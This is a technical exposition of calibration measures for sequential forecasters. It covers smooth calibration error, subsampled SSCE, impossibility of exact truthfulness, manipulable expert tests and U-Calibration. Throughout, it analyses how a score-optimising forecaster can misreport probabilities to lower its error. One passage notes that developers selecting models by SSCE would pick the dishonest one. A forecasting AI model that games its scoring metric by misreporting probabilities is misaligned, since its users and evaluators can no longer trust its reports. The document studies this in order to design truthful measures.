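One crude fix is to add √T to the smooth error. Honest reports have a smooth error of at most order √T, so after the addition, lying can improve the total by only a constant factor. But a forecaster who predicts every outcome perfectly then gets an error of √T instead of 0, which breaks completeness. Haghtalab and colleagues instead average the smooth error over random subsets of the forecasts, which keeps all three properties up to a constant factor. All of these lies require the forecaster to see earlier outcomes before making its next report, so they don't carry over directly to a fixed test set.

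### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra's theorem shows that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can also get a low calibration error. Their adversary knows the forecaster's method and all its earlier reports, but not its current report.

The forecaster has to randomise to defeat this adversary, so the noise comes from the forecaster rather than from the world or the score. If the adversary could predict each report, it would make the event happen whenever the report was 50% or lower and prevent it otherwise, as Gupta and Ramdas (2022) explain in *Faster online calibration without randomization*. Every report would then miss by at least half, and the ECE would be at least T/2.

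Foster's 1999 method shows how this works. Suppose the forecaster uses only the forecasts 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and tolerates an error of up to ten percentage points in each. If one of them is within tolerance so far, the forecaster uses it again. Otherwise, events must have been too frequent for one forecast and too rare for the next one up, because no frequency can be too low for the lowest forecast or too high for the highest. For example, it may have rained on 45% of the days with a 30% forecast, but on only 35% of the days with a 50% forecast. The forecaster picks one of these two at random. If the day stays dry, a forecast of 30% improves the record, and if it rains, a forecast of 50% does. The adversary doesn't know which forecast it is facing, so it can't keep making the record worse.

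Gupta and Ramdas found that the forecaster doesn't need randomness if it may report both values, as a range from 30% to 50%, and the scorer uses whichever end is closer to the outcome. In the example with five values, the ECE is then at most T/10 + 5.

Sergiu Hart gave another proof, which Dai and Fishelson (2026) build on in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*. Suppose the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy. It can work out the probability of each event and report it honestly, rounded to one of m evenly spaced values. Rounding adds an error of at most about T/m. Chance adds at most about √(mT), since each of the m pools has its own random error. When m is T^(1/3), both terms are T^(2/3). For a million events, that means 100 possible reports and an error of about 10,000 from each source, or 0.01 per forecast.

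This shows that the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy the adversary might use. The minimax theorem then implies that a single randomised strategy does equally well against all of them. So a forecaster that doesn't know the adversary's strategy can have a small error, just as an honest and well-informed one can. The argument proves that this randomised strategy exists but doesn't provide an efficient way to compute it.

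The T^(2/3) rate stood for more than two decades. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan et al., 2024) lowered the exponent by an unspecified amount, and *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gave an efficient forecaster that also beats the old rate. Dai and Fishelson proved the first explicit improvement, to about T^0.663. Dagan and colleagues also showed that an adversary can force an error of order T^0.544, even if it fixes all the outcomes in advance. For a million events, ignoring constants, the best achievable ECE is therefore between about 1,800 and 9,500.

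The lowest smooth calibration error that a forecaster can guarantee is of order √T. Qiao and Zheng showed that a forecaster can achieve this against any adversary, and a later method by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues does so without randomness. Ji and Gu proved in November 2026 that no forecaster can do better. Fair coins aren't enough to prove this lower bound, because a forecaster can cancel its errors on them with slightly biased reports, as in the example with 52%.

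Ji and Gu's adversary makes this correction expensive. It keeps track of the surplus of events over forecasts and tilts the next coin in the same direction. With 10,000 events and a surplus of 20, the next event has a 65% chance. To work off the surplus, the forecaster has to report more than 65%, and overestimates at such high reports no longer cancel the underestimates it made near 50%. If the surplus reaches √T/3 anyway, the adversary makes every remaining event happen, so the surplus can't shrink again. (It treats a shortfall in the mirror-image way.)

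An ignorant forecaster can thus guarantee a smooth calibration error of order √T on any sequence. An honest expert's error on independent noisy events is of the same order, so a low smooth calibration error is poor evidence that the forecaster knows anything.

### Tests that ignorance can pass

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, examine this problem from the point of view of a tester who wants to identify real experts. An expert announces a theory, which gives the probability of the next event after every possible history, and the tester accepts or rejects it after observing the outcomes. A reasonable test should rarely reject the true theory. Olszewski and Sandroni call a test manipulable if someone who knows nothing can choose a theory at random so that it will probably pass, whatever happens. Calibration tests are manipulable, and so are standard tests that use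 only the outcomes and the forecasts the expert actually made.

*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives a simple example of how to cheat. Suppose the tester accepts a theory if it gave the observed outcomes a higher probability than a benchmark did. The benchmark treats ten events as fair coin tosses, so it gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences a probability of 1/1,024. The ignorant expert picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. This theory beats the benchmark unless the excluded sequence occurs, so the expert passes with probability 1,023/1,024 whatever the outcomes are.

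The trick works because the test has only two results, and a tiny improvement on the benchmark is enough to pass. Under the logarithmic score, the same theory would gain about 0.001 in almost every case and lose an infinite amount in the remaining one.

Sandroni, and later Olszewski and Sandroni, proved that an ignorant expert can pass any test that is decided by a date fixed in advance and rarely rejects the true theory, whatever that theory is. The result again follows from the minimax theorem. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) describes a game in which nature chooses the true process and the expert tries to pass. An expert who knew nature's choice could pass by announcing it, so under the conditions of the theorem some random strategy passes whatever nature chooses.

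Tests without such a deadline can avoid this result. Dekel and Feinberg (2006), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, proposed a test that accepts each theory only on a "small" set of outcome sequences to which the theory gives probability 1. They showed that such a test can resist manipulation if the continuum hypothesis holds, an assumption about infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed an explicit test that doesn't need this assumption. It uses the whole theory, including its forecasts for histories that never occur, and every random strategy fails it on all but a small set of infinite sequences.

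These tests place no restriction on the world, but "small" is used in a topological sense, which implies little about probability. Olszewski and Sandroni note that for any finite list of processes, an ignorant expert can find a strategy that is very likely to pass under every process on the list. The tests are therefore much less useful in practice than they sound.

### Restricting the possible worlds

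Testing is easier if the tester can rule out some worlds. Suppose the tester knows that the events are independent tosses of one biased coin. The tester can ask the expert for the probability of heads, toss the coin 10,000 times and accept the answer if it is within 0.02 of the observed frequency. An expert who knows the probability will almost certainly pass, but an ignorant one has to guess, and passes only if the guess is within about 0.04 of the truth. Twelve possible coins can have probabilities of heads spaced 0.08 apart, so no guess is close to more than one of them. For at least one of these coins, an ignorant expert therefore has a chance of passing of about one in twelve or less, even if the expert guesses at random. More tosses and a smaller tolerance reduce that chance further.

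Pomatto found that a reliable test with a deadline exists if and only if, for some choice of weights, the weighted average of the possible worlds is almost perfectly distinguishable from every one of them. This average gives the forecasts of an observer who doesn't know which world is the real one. The biased coin meets the condition because the observer changes its forecasts as it learns from the tosses, while each possible world has a fixed probability of heads. The test then accepts the expert's theory if it gave the outcomes a higher probability than the observer's forecasts did. The example with ten tosses used the same comparison, but here the expert can't announce a theory that excludes one arbitrary sequence.

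The condition holds for Markov processes, in which the next outcome depends only on the current one, and for the class of all processes in which events far apart in time are nearly independent. *Testing theories with learnable and predictive representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) covers a still larger class. In its test, the expert must name a date by which it will have learned enough to make a precise prediction about later frequencies. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) restricts the world to processes in which the order of outcomes doesn't affect their probability. Under that restriction, there is a test that uses only the forecasts made and the outcomes, and that an ignorant expert can't manipulate, though a failure may never become apparent within a finite number of events.

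None of these restrictions requires the world to be noisy. The class that Al-Najjar and colleagues study includes deterministic processes, and its members are testable because they have patterns an expert can learn and use to predict. Uncertainty about small perturbations makes testing harder. Pomatto proves that no reliable test exists if the tester knows only that the true process is close to some baseline, meaning that the two are hard to tell apart from data. An ignorant expert can announce the baseline, and the tester can't bring that expert's chance of passing close to zero without also rejecting experts who are right.

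## Averaging the score over random subsets of the forecasts

To cancel its bad luck with false reports, a forecaster has to know which errors the scorer will add together. Haghtalab and colleagues designed a measure that takes this knowledge away. Imagine tossing a fair coin for every forecast in a finished record, keeping the forecasts that get heads, and computing the smooth calibration error of those alone. The Subsampled Smooth Calibration Error, or SSCE, is the average result over all the ways the tosses could fall:

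SSCE = average over subsets S of [ maximum over f of Σ over events in S of f(r)(x − r) ].

The symbols r, x and f mean the same as in the smooth calibration error, and all 2^T subsets count equally.

Nobody has to toss these coins, because the averaging is part of the formula. The noise therefore comes from the scorer rather than the world. The same record always gets the same score, and the forecaster may know the whole formula. A record of 300 forecasts has about 10⁹⁰ subsets, so in practice a scorer would have to estimate the average from a sample.

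SSCE averages the score over subsets rather than taking the worst one. This matters because a scorer who looked for the worst subset of 100 coin tosses could pick exactly the tosses that landed heads, and no forecaster could look calibrated on them. Haghtalab and colleagues make this point about an earlier, stricter notion of calibration that requires good results on every subset in a chosen family.

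### Why cancelling stops working

The error of a random subset has two parts. The first is half the error of the whole record, because the scorer keeps each forecast with probability 1/2. The second is a random deviation that depends on which forecasts the scorer keeps. A forecaster that sees the outcomes can bring the first part to zero, but it can't cancel the second, because the deviation arises only after the last report.

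Each of the 100 blocks from the previous section has a fair coin, an event that is certain not to happen and one that is certain to happen. A forecast of 50% always misses by 1/2, and randomly keeping or dropping it adds 1/16 to the variance of the subset's error. The honest forecaster makes 100 such forecasts, so the selection contributes a variance of 6.25, and the coin outcomes contribute another 6.25. The coin outcomes add no variance for the dishonest forecaster, but it forecasts 50% twice as often, so the selection alone contributes 12.5. Both have an expected SSCE of about 2.8, whereas the ordinary smooth error was about 4 for the honest forecaster and 0 for the dishonest one.

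The tie is exact, but it applies only to this lie, which involves more false reports than necessary. In the version where all the coin tosses come first, the forecaster can wait for the final count and then make only as many false reports as it needs, about eight on average.

| Forecaster | Forecasts of 50% | Variance from luck | Variance from selection | Expected SSCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 2.8 |
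| Lies in every block | 200 | 0 | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| Lies only after the last coin | about 108 | 0 | about 6.75 | 2.1 |

The economical lie still beats honesty by about a quarter. With more coins, the ratio of the honest error to the dishonest one rises toward a limit of √2, or about 1.41. Under the ordinary smooth error, the dishonest forecaster gets 0 however many coins there are.

### The theorem

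Haghtalab and colleagues prove that this limit on the gain from lying holds in general. There is a constant c such that, for every number of forecasts and every process whose outcomes don't react to the reports,

expected SSCE of truthful reports ≤ c × OPT,

where OPT is again the lowest expected error any strategy can achieve. In the notation of the first section, SSCE is (c, 0)-truthful. The events may depend on each other, and an adversary may choose their probabilities exactly. The theorem doesn't need outcome noise either.

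SSCE is also complete and sound. A forecaster who always predicts the opposite of what happens gets a score of at least T/4. One who always predicts 60% for a coin that lands heads 30% of the time gets at least 0.15T, because the random subset includes half of the forecasts on average, and each is too high by 0.3 on average.

The proof shows that the honest error and the best possible error are both governed by the total variance of the outcomes,

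V = Σ p(1 − p),

where p is the true probability of each event given what came before. For 100 fair coins, V is 25. Both errors are of the order of the expected value of γ(V), where γ(V) equals V when V is below 1 and √V when it is larger. If two quantities are each within a constant factor of a third, they are within a constant factor of each other.

For honest reports, the difference between outcome and report averages zero at every step, whatever has happened before. The differences therefore add up like the steps of a random walk, so their sum is typically of size √V. The smooth error uses the weights f that make the sum as large as possible. Because similar reports must get similar weights, this choice raises the error by at most a constant factor.

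Dependent events make this harder, because V may then depend on luck. Suppose a process tosses coins until heads are well ahead, after which every event is certain. It tends to stop tossing when the honest forecaster's error is large for the number of tosses so far. To show that this has a limited effect on the average error, Haghtalab and colleagues split the tosses into periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Once a period begins, the sum changes during it by at most about the square root of the period's length, on average, wherever the process stops. These square roots grow geometrically, so their total is at most a constant times the last one. The expected error is therefore at most a constant times the expected square root of the number of tosses.

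The other half of the proof must cover every possible strategy. Suppose an event has a 70% chance. A report above 50% misses by more than 0.5 if the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time, and a report below 50% misses by that much 70% of the time. For any probability p, the chance of such a large miss is at least p(1 − p) whatever the forecaster reports, so the number of large misses, N, has an expected value at least as large as that of V. The scorer keeps or drops each large miss at random, which gives the subset's error a standard deviation of at least √N/4. Other errors can shift the sum, but they can't reduce its average size below a constant times √N.

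The separate rule for small V covers rare events. If the only uncertain event has a 1% chance, V is 0.0099 and its square root is about 0.1. The honest forecaster's expected SSCE is 0.0099, so the error follows V rather than its square root.

A low SSCE is no better evidence of knowledge than a low smooth calibration error. The SSCE of any record is at most half its smooth calibration error plus a constant times √T. Haghtalab and colleagues combine this bound with the result for adversarial sequences and conclude that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can keep its SSCE to order √T without randomising its reports.

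### What a constant factor leaves open

The theorem limits the reward for lying but doesn't remove it, so a forecaster that optimizes only for its score, and can find the best strategy, will still lie. In the coins-first example, if a million coins are followed by enough certain events, the honest forecaster has an expected SSCE of about 282 and the dishonest one about 199. The difference of 83 is only 0.00008 per forecast. But developers who choose between the two models by expected SSCE will choose the dishonest one, however small the gap.

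When events are rare, a forecaster can use a simpler lie, which is to report 0%. Suppose again that a record has only one uncertain event, with a 1% chance. An honest report of 1% has an expected SSCE of 0.0099, while a report of 0% has one of 0.005, because it is exactly right 99 times out of 100. For still rarer events, the ratio of the honest score to the dishonest one approaches 2, so c has to be at least 2. The incentive to report 0% can remain when a record has many such events. With 100 independent events that each have a 1% chance, honest reports have an expected SSCE of about 0.60, and reporting 0% for all of them gives 0.50. With 1,000 events, reporting 0% is much worse, with an expected error of 5 against less than 2 for honest reports. In short records, though, a forecaster that optimises SSCE hard will understate small risks, which may be the ones people most want to hear about.

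Haghtalab and colleagues don't give a value for c. Multiplying the explicit constants in their proof gives roughly 20 million. The true value is probably far smaller, because several steps of the proof are loose. But the theorem alone doesn't rule out processes in which lying helps a forecaster much more than it does in these examples.

### Why no measure is exactly truthful

Haghtalab and colleagues left open whether a complete and sound measure could avoid the constant factor. In August 2026, Gokul and colleagues proved that none can.

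They start with measures that ignore the order of the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster predicts whether each of n fair coins will land heads, then predicts n events that are certain to happen. With probability 1/2ⁿ, all the coins land tails. An honest forecaster's record then contains n forecasts of 50% for events that didn't happen and n forecasts of 100% for events that did, so it looks badly miscalibrated. If the forecaster instead keeps saying 50% for the certain events, half of all the events given 50% happen, and the record looks perfectly calibrated. A measure that distinguishes good calibration from bad must therefore give the second record a better score when n is large.

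The dishonest forecaster lies only if every coin lands tails. It does better in that case and equally well in all others, so its expected error is lower. For n = 10, this happens once in 1,024 attempts on average. Under ECE, the honest record then has an error of 5 and the dishonest one an error of 0, so the lie lowers the expected error by about 0.005.

A measure might avoid this problem by taking order into account, for example by ignoring certain events that come after a run of coins. Gokul and colleagues cover every such measure with a hybrid argument, a technique that changes one random object into another a piece at a time.

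In one kind of random record, every report is 50% and every event is a fair coin toss. In another, each entry is equally likely to be a report of 50% for an event that doesn't happen or a report of 100% for an event that does. The first kind is calibrated, but the second isn't, because events given 50% never happen. For large enough T, a complete and sound measure must therefore give the second kind a higher expected error, by an amount Δ.

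We can turn the first kind of record into the second by replacing its entries one at a time, from the beginning. After m replacements, the first m entries come from the miscalibrated source and the rest from the calibrated one. The expected error rises by Δ over all T replacements, so at least one replacement, say that of entry m, must raise it by Δ/T or more. The entries before and after m have the same distribution with or without this replacement. Entry m itself changes only when its event happens, in which case the report goes from 50% to 100%. So if event m happens and fair coins follow, a report of 50% gives a lower expected error than a report of 100%, averaged over the possible earlier entries. Therefore, 50% must be the better report after at least one specific list of earlier entries.

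That list contains only reports of 50% for events that didn't happen and reports of 100% for events that did. An honest forecaster can arrive at it in a world where each event reported at 50% is a fair coin flip, with heads meaning the event happens, and each event reported at 100% is certain. Event m is also certain, all later events are fair coin flips, and all the events are independent. If every coin before event m lands tails, the honest forecaster's record matches the list, and its truthful report for event m is 100%. A forecaster that reports 50% for event m in this case, and is honest everywhere else, has a lower expected error than the honest forecaster.

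The same argument gives a lower bound on the gain. The replacement raised the error by at least Δ/T on average, but it changed anything only in the half of cases where event m happens, so in those cases the advantage of saying 50% is at least 2Δ/T. There are at most T − 1 coins before event m, so they all land tails with probability at least 1/2^(T−1). Multiplying the two gives

gain from lying ≥ 4Δ / (T × 2^T).

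For ECE per forecast and T = 100, Δ is about 0.21, and the bound guarantees a gain of only about 7 × 10⁻³³. Gokul and colleagues can make the bound shrink more slowly by using coins with a small chance of heads, which make the required run of tails more likely. For any factor r below 1, such as 0.99, the gain is then at least a constant times r^T once T is large enough. This minimum applies to every complete and sound measure, but some measures, such as ECE, can reward lying much more.

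Pahan Dewasurendra independently proved related impossibility results in two manuscripts from 2026. According to Gokul and colleagues, the results differ in their definitions. Dewasurendra requires truthfulness on every process, including those with dependent events, and this stronger requirement is easier to prove impossible. But Dewasurendra's completeness and soundness conditions are closer to those of Haghtalab and colleagues, which mainly cover forecasters who give the same report every time. The hybrid argument needs conditions that also cover varying reports, because its miscalibrated record contains two different ones.

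Gokul and colleagues also prove a version for the weaker conditions. If a measure is exactly truthful on every process, then the expected error of always reporting q for a coin with a higher probability p is at most

p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))

times the error of honestly reporting p. For a coin with a 75% chance of heads and a constant report of 50%, the factor is 3. Soundness requires the error of the false report to grow in proportion to T. Honest reports must then have an error of at least a third of that, which violates completeness. The reason is that the first forecast in any exactly truthful measure has to behave as if a proper scoring rule applied to it, and so does each later one in turn. The measure then inherits the defect of proper scoring rules, which charge honest forecasters for ordinary luck.

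All of these results concern forecasters who see each outcome before making the next report. Hartline and colleagues showed that exact truthfulness is possible on a fixed test set.

### A measure that is almost exactly truthful

Some gain from lying is unavoidable, but the measure that Gokul and colleagues build from a calibration measure and the Brier score makes it very small. If E is the smooth calibration error per forecast and B is the average Brier score, the measure is

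max(E − T^(−α), 0) + T^(−α) × B,

where α is a number between 0 and 1/2. T^(−α) is both the threshold, or allowance for bad luck, and the weight of the Brier term.

With the threshold alone, honesty would be almost optimal, but so would many kinds of dishonesty, since every record below the threshold scores 0. The Brier term breaks these ties in favour of honesty, but its weight is too small to deter lying without the threshold. In the earlier example with fair coins, the forecaster reported 52% for about 1,750 tosses to offset a surplus of heads. These lies add only about 0.7 to its total Brier score, while its total smooth calibration error is about 32 lower than an honest forecaster's. The threshold removes that benefit, so even a small Brier penalty is enough to deter such lies.

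The proof is short. Let v be the average variance of the outcomes, which is at most 1/4. Gokul and colleagues show that an honest forecaster's expected excess over the threshold is at most ηv, where η = exp(−T^(1−2α)/32) once T is large enough. Its expected Brier term is exactly T^(−α)v, and no strategy can have a smaller one. An honest forecaster's score is therefore at most

1 + η / T^(−α)

times that of the best strategy, and for large T this is at most 1 + exp(−T^(1−2α)/64). The bound holds for dependent events too. It doesn't need a minimum amount of outcome noise, because the bound on the excess shrinks together with the variance.

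For T = 1,000,000 and α = 1/4, the threshold is 0.032 per forecast. T^(1−2α) is 1,000, which satisfies the theorem's requirement that it be at least 200 (40,000 forecasts for this α). Since exp(−1,000/64) is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, lying can improve the score by at most 1.6 parts in ten million. If all the events are fair coin flips, the honest score is about 0.0079, and lying could gain at most about 10⁻⁹ per forecast. Exact truthfulness is impossible, but a gain this small is negligible for most purposes.

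### What the threshold hides

On a million fair coins, an honest forecaster's smooth error is typically about 0.0004 per forecast. The threshold meant to allow for this luck is about eighty times larger, so real miscalibration can go undetected.

Suppose a forecaster says 53% for all million coins. Its smooth error is 0.03, just below the threshold, so the calibration term is almost certainly 0. Only the Brier term penalizes the mistake, raising the score from 0.00791 to 0.00793, or by 0.36%. The difference is far larger under SSCE, which gives the honest forecaster a total of about 282 and this one about 15,000. The threshold can also hide concentrated errors. A forecaster that is right and certain about 970,000 events, but gives a probability of 0 to 30,000 others that all happen, also has a smooth error of 0.03. This measure would be a poor choice if those 30,000 events were the ones that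 mattered.

Forecasters still have as much reason to be honest, because the Brier term penalises every misreport. But the score is hard to read as a measure of calibration. A reader can't tell from a score of 0.00793 whether the forecaster was slightly biased or the events were slightly noisier. Calibration measures were meant to solve this problem with the Brier score.

The threshold shrinks as T grows, so any fixed miscalibration eventually exceeds it, and the measure is sound. But with α = 1/4, the threshold falls to one percentage point only at 100 million forecasts. A larger α lowers the threshold faster but weakens the guarantee. With α = 0.4, the threshold at a million forecasts is only 0.004, but the proof's bound doesn't apply until there are more than 300 billion forecasts. Honest forecasters would probably stay below the lower threshold with far fewer forecasts, so a better proof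 may be possible.

The same construction works with other calibration measures in place of the smooth error, but some need a much higher threshold. Gokul and colleagues prove the guarantee for interval calibration error with a threshold of about 1.7 at a million forecasts in the comparable setting. The error can't exceed 1 per forecast, so the calibration term would always be 0. It can affect the score only beyond about 85 million forecasts.

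Small errors can also be costly to people who act on the forecasts. Suppose someone can pay 52 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the event happens. If the forecaster says 53% for every fair coin, this person buys every ticket and loses an average of two cents on each, or $20,000 over a million events. A measure meant to protect such people has to rule out such losses for every possible price. Qiao and Zhao observe that no earlier measure, including SSCE, both did this and was truthful.

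## A worst-case environment for scores that protect decision-makers

In the ticket example, forecasts that were too high by three percentage points cost one buyer $20,000. A scorer could detect this problem by calculating the buyer's loss, but public forecasts have many users making different decisions, and the scorer usually doesn't know what they are. If a score covered all of those decisions, anyone could act on forecasts with a low error on that score without checking whether they suit a particular purpose.

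### Regret and U-Calibration

Suppose a person treats each forecast as the true probability and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Their regret is how much more they would have earned by always taking the single action that turned out best overall. If the regret is zero or negative, trusting the forecasts was at least as good as ignoring them. This is a modest standard, since a forecaster meets it by giving the same forecast every day, the overall frequency of rain.

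A good Brier score doesn't guarantee low regret, as Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) show in *U-Calibration*. In their example, scaled to 1,000 events, 500 events happen and 500 don't. The forecaster reports only 0 or 1, and is right about 80% of each group. Its total Brier score is 200, which beats the 250 for always reporting 50%. Someone who must bet on or against every event wins 0.9 or loses 0.1 by betting on it, and wins 0.1 or loses 0.9 by betting against it. Always betting on the event earns 400, but following the forecasts earns only 300. Compared with always betting on the event, following the forecasts gains 80 on events that don't happen, but loses 180 on the 100 events that the forecaster wrongly ruled out. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper scoring rule has this defect for some decision.

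They therefore proposed the U-Calibration error, the largest regret of anyone whose payoffs lie between −1 and 1. This matches the earlier definition in terms of proper scoring rules, because a person's payoff from trusting a forecast works like a proper score, in that nobody gains on average from acting on a false probability instead of the true one.

To find the U-Calibration error to within a factor of two, it is enough to consider people who trade one ticket per event at a fixed price α. The ticket is worth 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. They buy if the forecast is above α and sell if it is below. Let N₋ be the number of forecasts below α and X₋ the number of those events that happened, and define N₊ and X₊ in the same way for forecasts above α. Always buying would have changed only the decisions to sell, for a gain of 2(X₋ − αN₋). Always selling would have gained 2(αN₊ − X₊).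 The largest such gain at any price is the V-Calibration error:

V = 2 × maximum over α of max(X₋ − αN₋, αN₊ − X₊).

Qiao and Zhao call a calibration measure decision-theoretic if, on every record, it is at least some fixed fraction of the U-Calibration error. A low value of the measure then guarantees low regret for every decision-maker. ECE qualifies, because no decision-maker's regret can exceed four times the ECE.

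Some measures offer a stronger guarantee, based on swap regret. Swap regret compares a person's results with what they would have earned by replacing each action with another, such as carrying an umbrella whenever they had left it at home, and vice versa. Hu and Wu's Calibration Decision Loss, from *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), is the largest swap regret across all bounded decision problems. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that swap regret matters mainly when whoever controls the events cares what the decision-maker does, as in a game, and that its benefits are less obvious for events like the weather. Swap regret is never smaller than ordinary regret, so a measure that bounds swap regret also bounds ordinary regret and is therefore decision-theoretic too.

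### A tiny change can flip an action

Suppose someone carries an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50%, and gets a payoff of 1 each day this turns out to be the right choice. In *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025) imagine a forecaster who says 50.01% on half of the days, which all stay dry, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always rains. Over 100 days, this person carries the umbrella on all 50 dry days and gets wet on the other 50, for a total payoff of 0. Carrying it every day would have been right 50 times, so the regret is 50.

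If the forecaster had said 50% every day, the forecasts would have been perfectly calibrated and nobody would have had any regret. Changing each forecast by only 0.01 percentage points in this way reduces the smooth calibration error from about 0.005 to 0, but the V-Calibration error from about 50 to 0. The V-Calibration error would fall by about as much if the two original forecasts were even closer to 50%, as long as they were on opposite sides of it.

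Qiao and Zhao use the same kind of record to show that every complete, decision-theoretic measure is discontinuous. A complete measure, in their sense, must give the perfectly calibrated record a negligible error per forecast. A decision-theoretic measure must give the other record an error proportional to T, even if its forecasts are arbitrarily close to 50%.

Kleinberg and colleagues describe U-Calibration as robust to slight perturbations, but their proof uses a favourable one. The proof starts with reports of 50% and moves each slightly towards what happened, which can't increase anyone's regret. In the umbrella example, each report is slightly on the wrong side.

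### An environment that finds the worst threshold

The umbrella forecasts were badly wrong, so a high error was appropriate. To penalize honesty, an adversary has to produce the same pattern with correct probabilities. Qiao and Zhao do this with a binary search, which locates a number by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The forecaster knows that the first event has a probability of 1/2 and that each event t raises the next event's probability by ε/2ᵗ if it happens and lowers it by the same amount if it doesn't.

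In an example with four events, ε = 0.01 and the outcomes are 1, 0, 0, 1. The probability starts at 0.5, rises by 0.005, falls by 0.0025 and then by 0.00125, and finally rises by 0.000625, ending at 0.501875. A trader could happen to face exactly that price and act on the honest forecasts.

| Event | Honest forecast | Trade at 0.501875 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Sell | Happens |
| 2 | 0.505 | Buy | Doesn't happen |
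| 3 | 0.5025 | Buy | Doesn't happen |
| 4 | 0.50125 | Sell | Happens |

All four trades are wrong, and together they lose 2. Always selling would have gained 0.0075, so the regret is 2.0075. If the forecaster had said 50% every time, the V-Calibration error would have been 0, because exactly half of the events happened.

The same thing happens whatever the outcomes are. If event t happens, the probability rises by ε/2ᵗ, and all later moves add up to less than that, so the final value stays above the forecast for event t and a trader at that price will have sold. If event t doesn't happen, the final value stays below the forecast, and the trader will have bought.

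With T events, at least T/2 of these wrong trades are either all purchases or all sales. Since the price is within ε of 1/2, correcting them would have gained at least (1/2 − ε)T. For T = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, the honest forecaster's V-Calibration error is at least 4,990.

A forecaster who always says 1/2 has an error of twice the difference between the number of events that happen and T/2. For 10,000 fair coin flips, this difference averages about 40 by chance. The slight bias in the probabilities can shift it by at most εT = 10, so the expected error is about 80. If ε is at most of order 1/√T, the dishonest forecaster's error is of order √T and the honest forecaster's is of order T.

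Even an ignorant forecaster can do better than the honest expert here. Kleinberg and colleagues give a method that reports random values near the frequency of events so far. Its expected U-Calibration error is of order √T on any sequence that doesn't depend on the reports.

### Why subsampling doesn't help

Averaging over random subsets removes most of the gain from lies that cancel bad luck, such as reporting 5/8 for fair coins to lower the U-Calibration error. But in the binary-search environment there is no bad luck to cancel. The trader at the final price is wrong about every event, including all those in any subset the scorer might pick.

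A random subset of 10,000 forecasts contains 5,000 on average, so the honest forecaster's average error is still at least 2,495. A dishonest forecaster who always says 1/2 has an average error of about 56. The honest forecaster's error still grows in proportion to T, while the dishonest forecaster's grows in proportion to √T.

### The general theorem

Qiao and Zhao prove that changing the measure can't solve this problem. For any complete, decision-theoretic measure, there is some environment of this kind where honest reports get an error of order T, while a forecaster who always says 1/2 does about as well as they would on fair coins.

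In the first half of the proof, the binary search guarantees that honest reports have a U-Calibration error of order T. The search requires an adversary that can set each probability exactly and base it on earlier outcomes. A decision-theoretic measure is at least a fixed fraction of the U-Calibration error, so honest reports also have an error of order T under that measure.

The second half concerns the forecaster who always says 1/2. On fair coins, completeness limits this forecaster's expected error to some f(T) that is negligible per forecast. The events in the binary search aren't quite fair coins, but each probability is within ε of 1/2. One can therefore generate the two sequences side by side so that they differ with probability at most εT. When they do differ, the error is at most T, because Qiao and Zhao consider only measures with that maximum. The expected error in the binary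 search is then at most

f(T) + εT².

The adversary can choose ε = f(T)/T², which makes the bound 2f(T). This step again needs unlimited precision, because ε may have to be very small. If T is 10,000 and f(T) is 100, ε is one in a million.

Neither a constant factor nor an additive allowance that is negligible per forecast can close the gap between f(T) and T. The proof needs every premise except soundness. The result implies that the subsampled smooth error can't be decision-theoretic. Proper scoring rules are exempt only because they aren't complete.

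The adversary also has to respond to outcomes. Suppose ten independent events have slightly different probabilities close to 1/2, all fixed in advance. For some trader to be wrong about all ten, the events that happen must be exactly those with the lowest probabilities. This is true of only 11 of the 1,024 possible sets of outcomes, whereas the binary search produces such a trader every time. For independent events, Qiao and Zhao give a measure that is complete, decision-theoretic and truthful to within a constant factor.

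Gokul and colleagues prove only an exponentially small unavoidable gain from lying for complete and sound measures in general. For measures that protect every decision-maker, the unavoidable gain is proportional to T.

### A large reward for a small lie

Reporting 1/2 in this environment is only a tiny lie, though. It misstates each probability by less than ε, which adds less than ε² per forecast to the expected Brier score. With ε = 0.001, the total added over 10,000 forecasts is less than 0.01, and rounding every probability to the nearest percentage point would produce the same reports. The theorem therefore proves that such measures can greatly reward rounding, but not that they must reward seriously misleading forecasts.

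It is also unclear whom the lie protects, because the damaging price is known only after the last event. For anyone whose price is fixed in advance, honest forecasts give the highest expected payoff, and the expected regret is at most of order √T. Suppose a million traders face prices spread evenly between 0.499 and 0.501. Each outcome halves the range of prices at which a trader has been wrong every time, so after about 20 events only one trader has always been wrong. From then on, nearly all the forecasts are on the same side of this trader's price, so the trader keeps taking the same action and is wrong about half the time.

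U-Calibration finds the regret of the worst-affected person for each possible sequence of outcomes, then averages over the sequences. The alternative is to average each person's regret first, then take the largest average. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the two measures but suspect they are interchangeable for most practical purposes. In this environment, honest reports give an error of order T under the first measure and at most order √T under the second. But a scorer can't calculate the second from a single record, because it depends on outcomes that could have occurred but didn't.

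### Decision-makers who round

The discontinuity also depends on people acting on the exact forecast. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a simple rule. A person randomly rounds each forecast to one of the two nearest points on a grid, with probabilities set so that the rounded value equals the forecast on average, and then acts on the rounded value. If the umbrella carrier rounds to multiples of 1/32, both 50.01% and 49.99% become 50% more than 99% of the time, so the carrier does the same thing nearly every day and is right about half the time.

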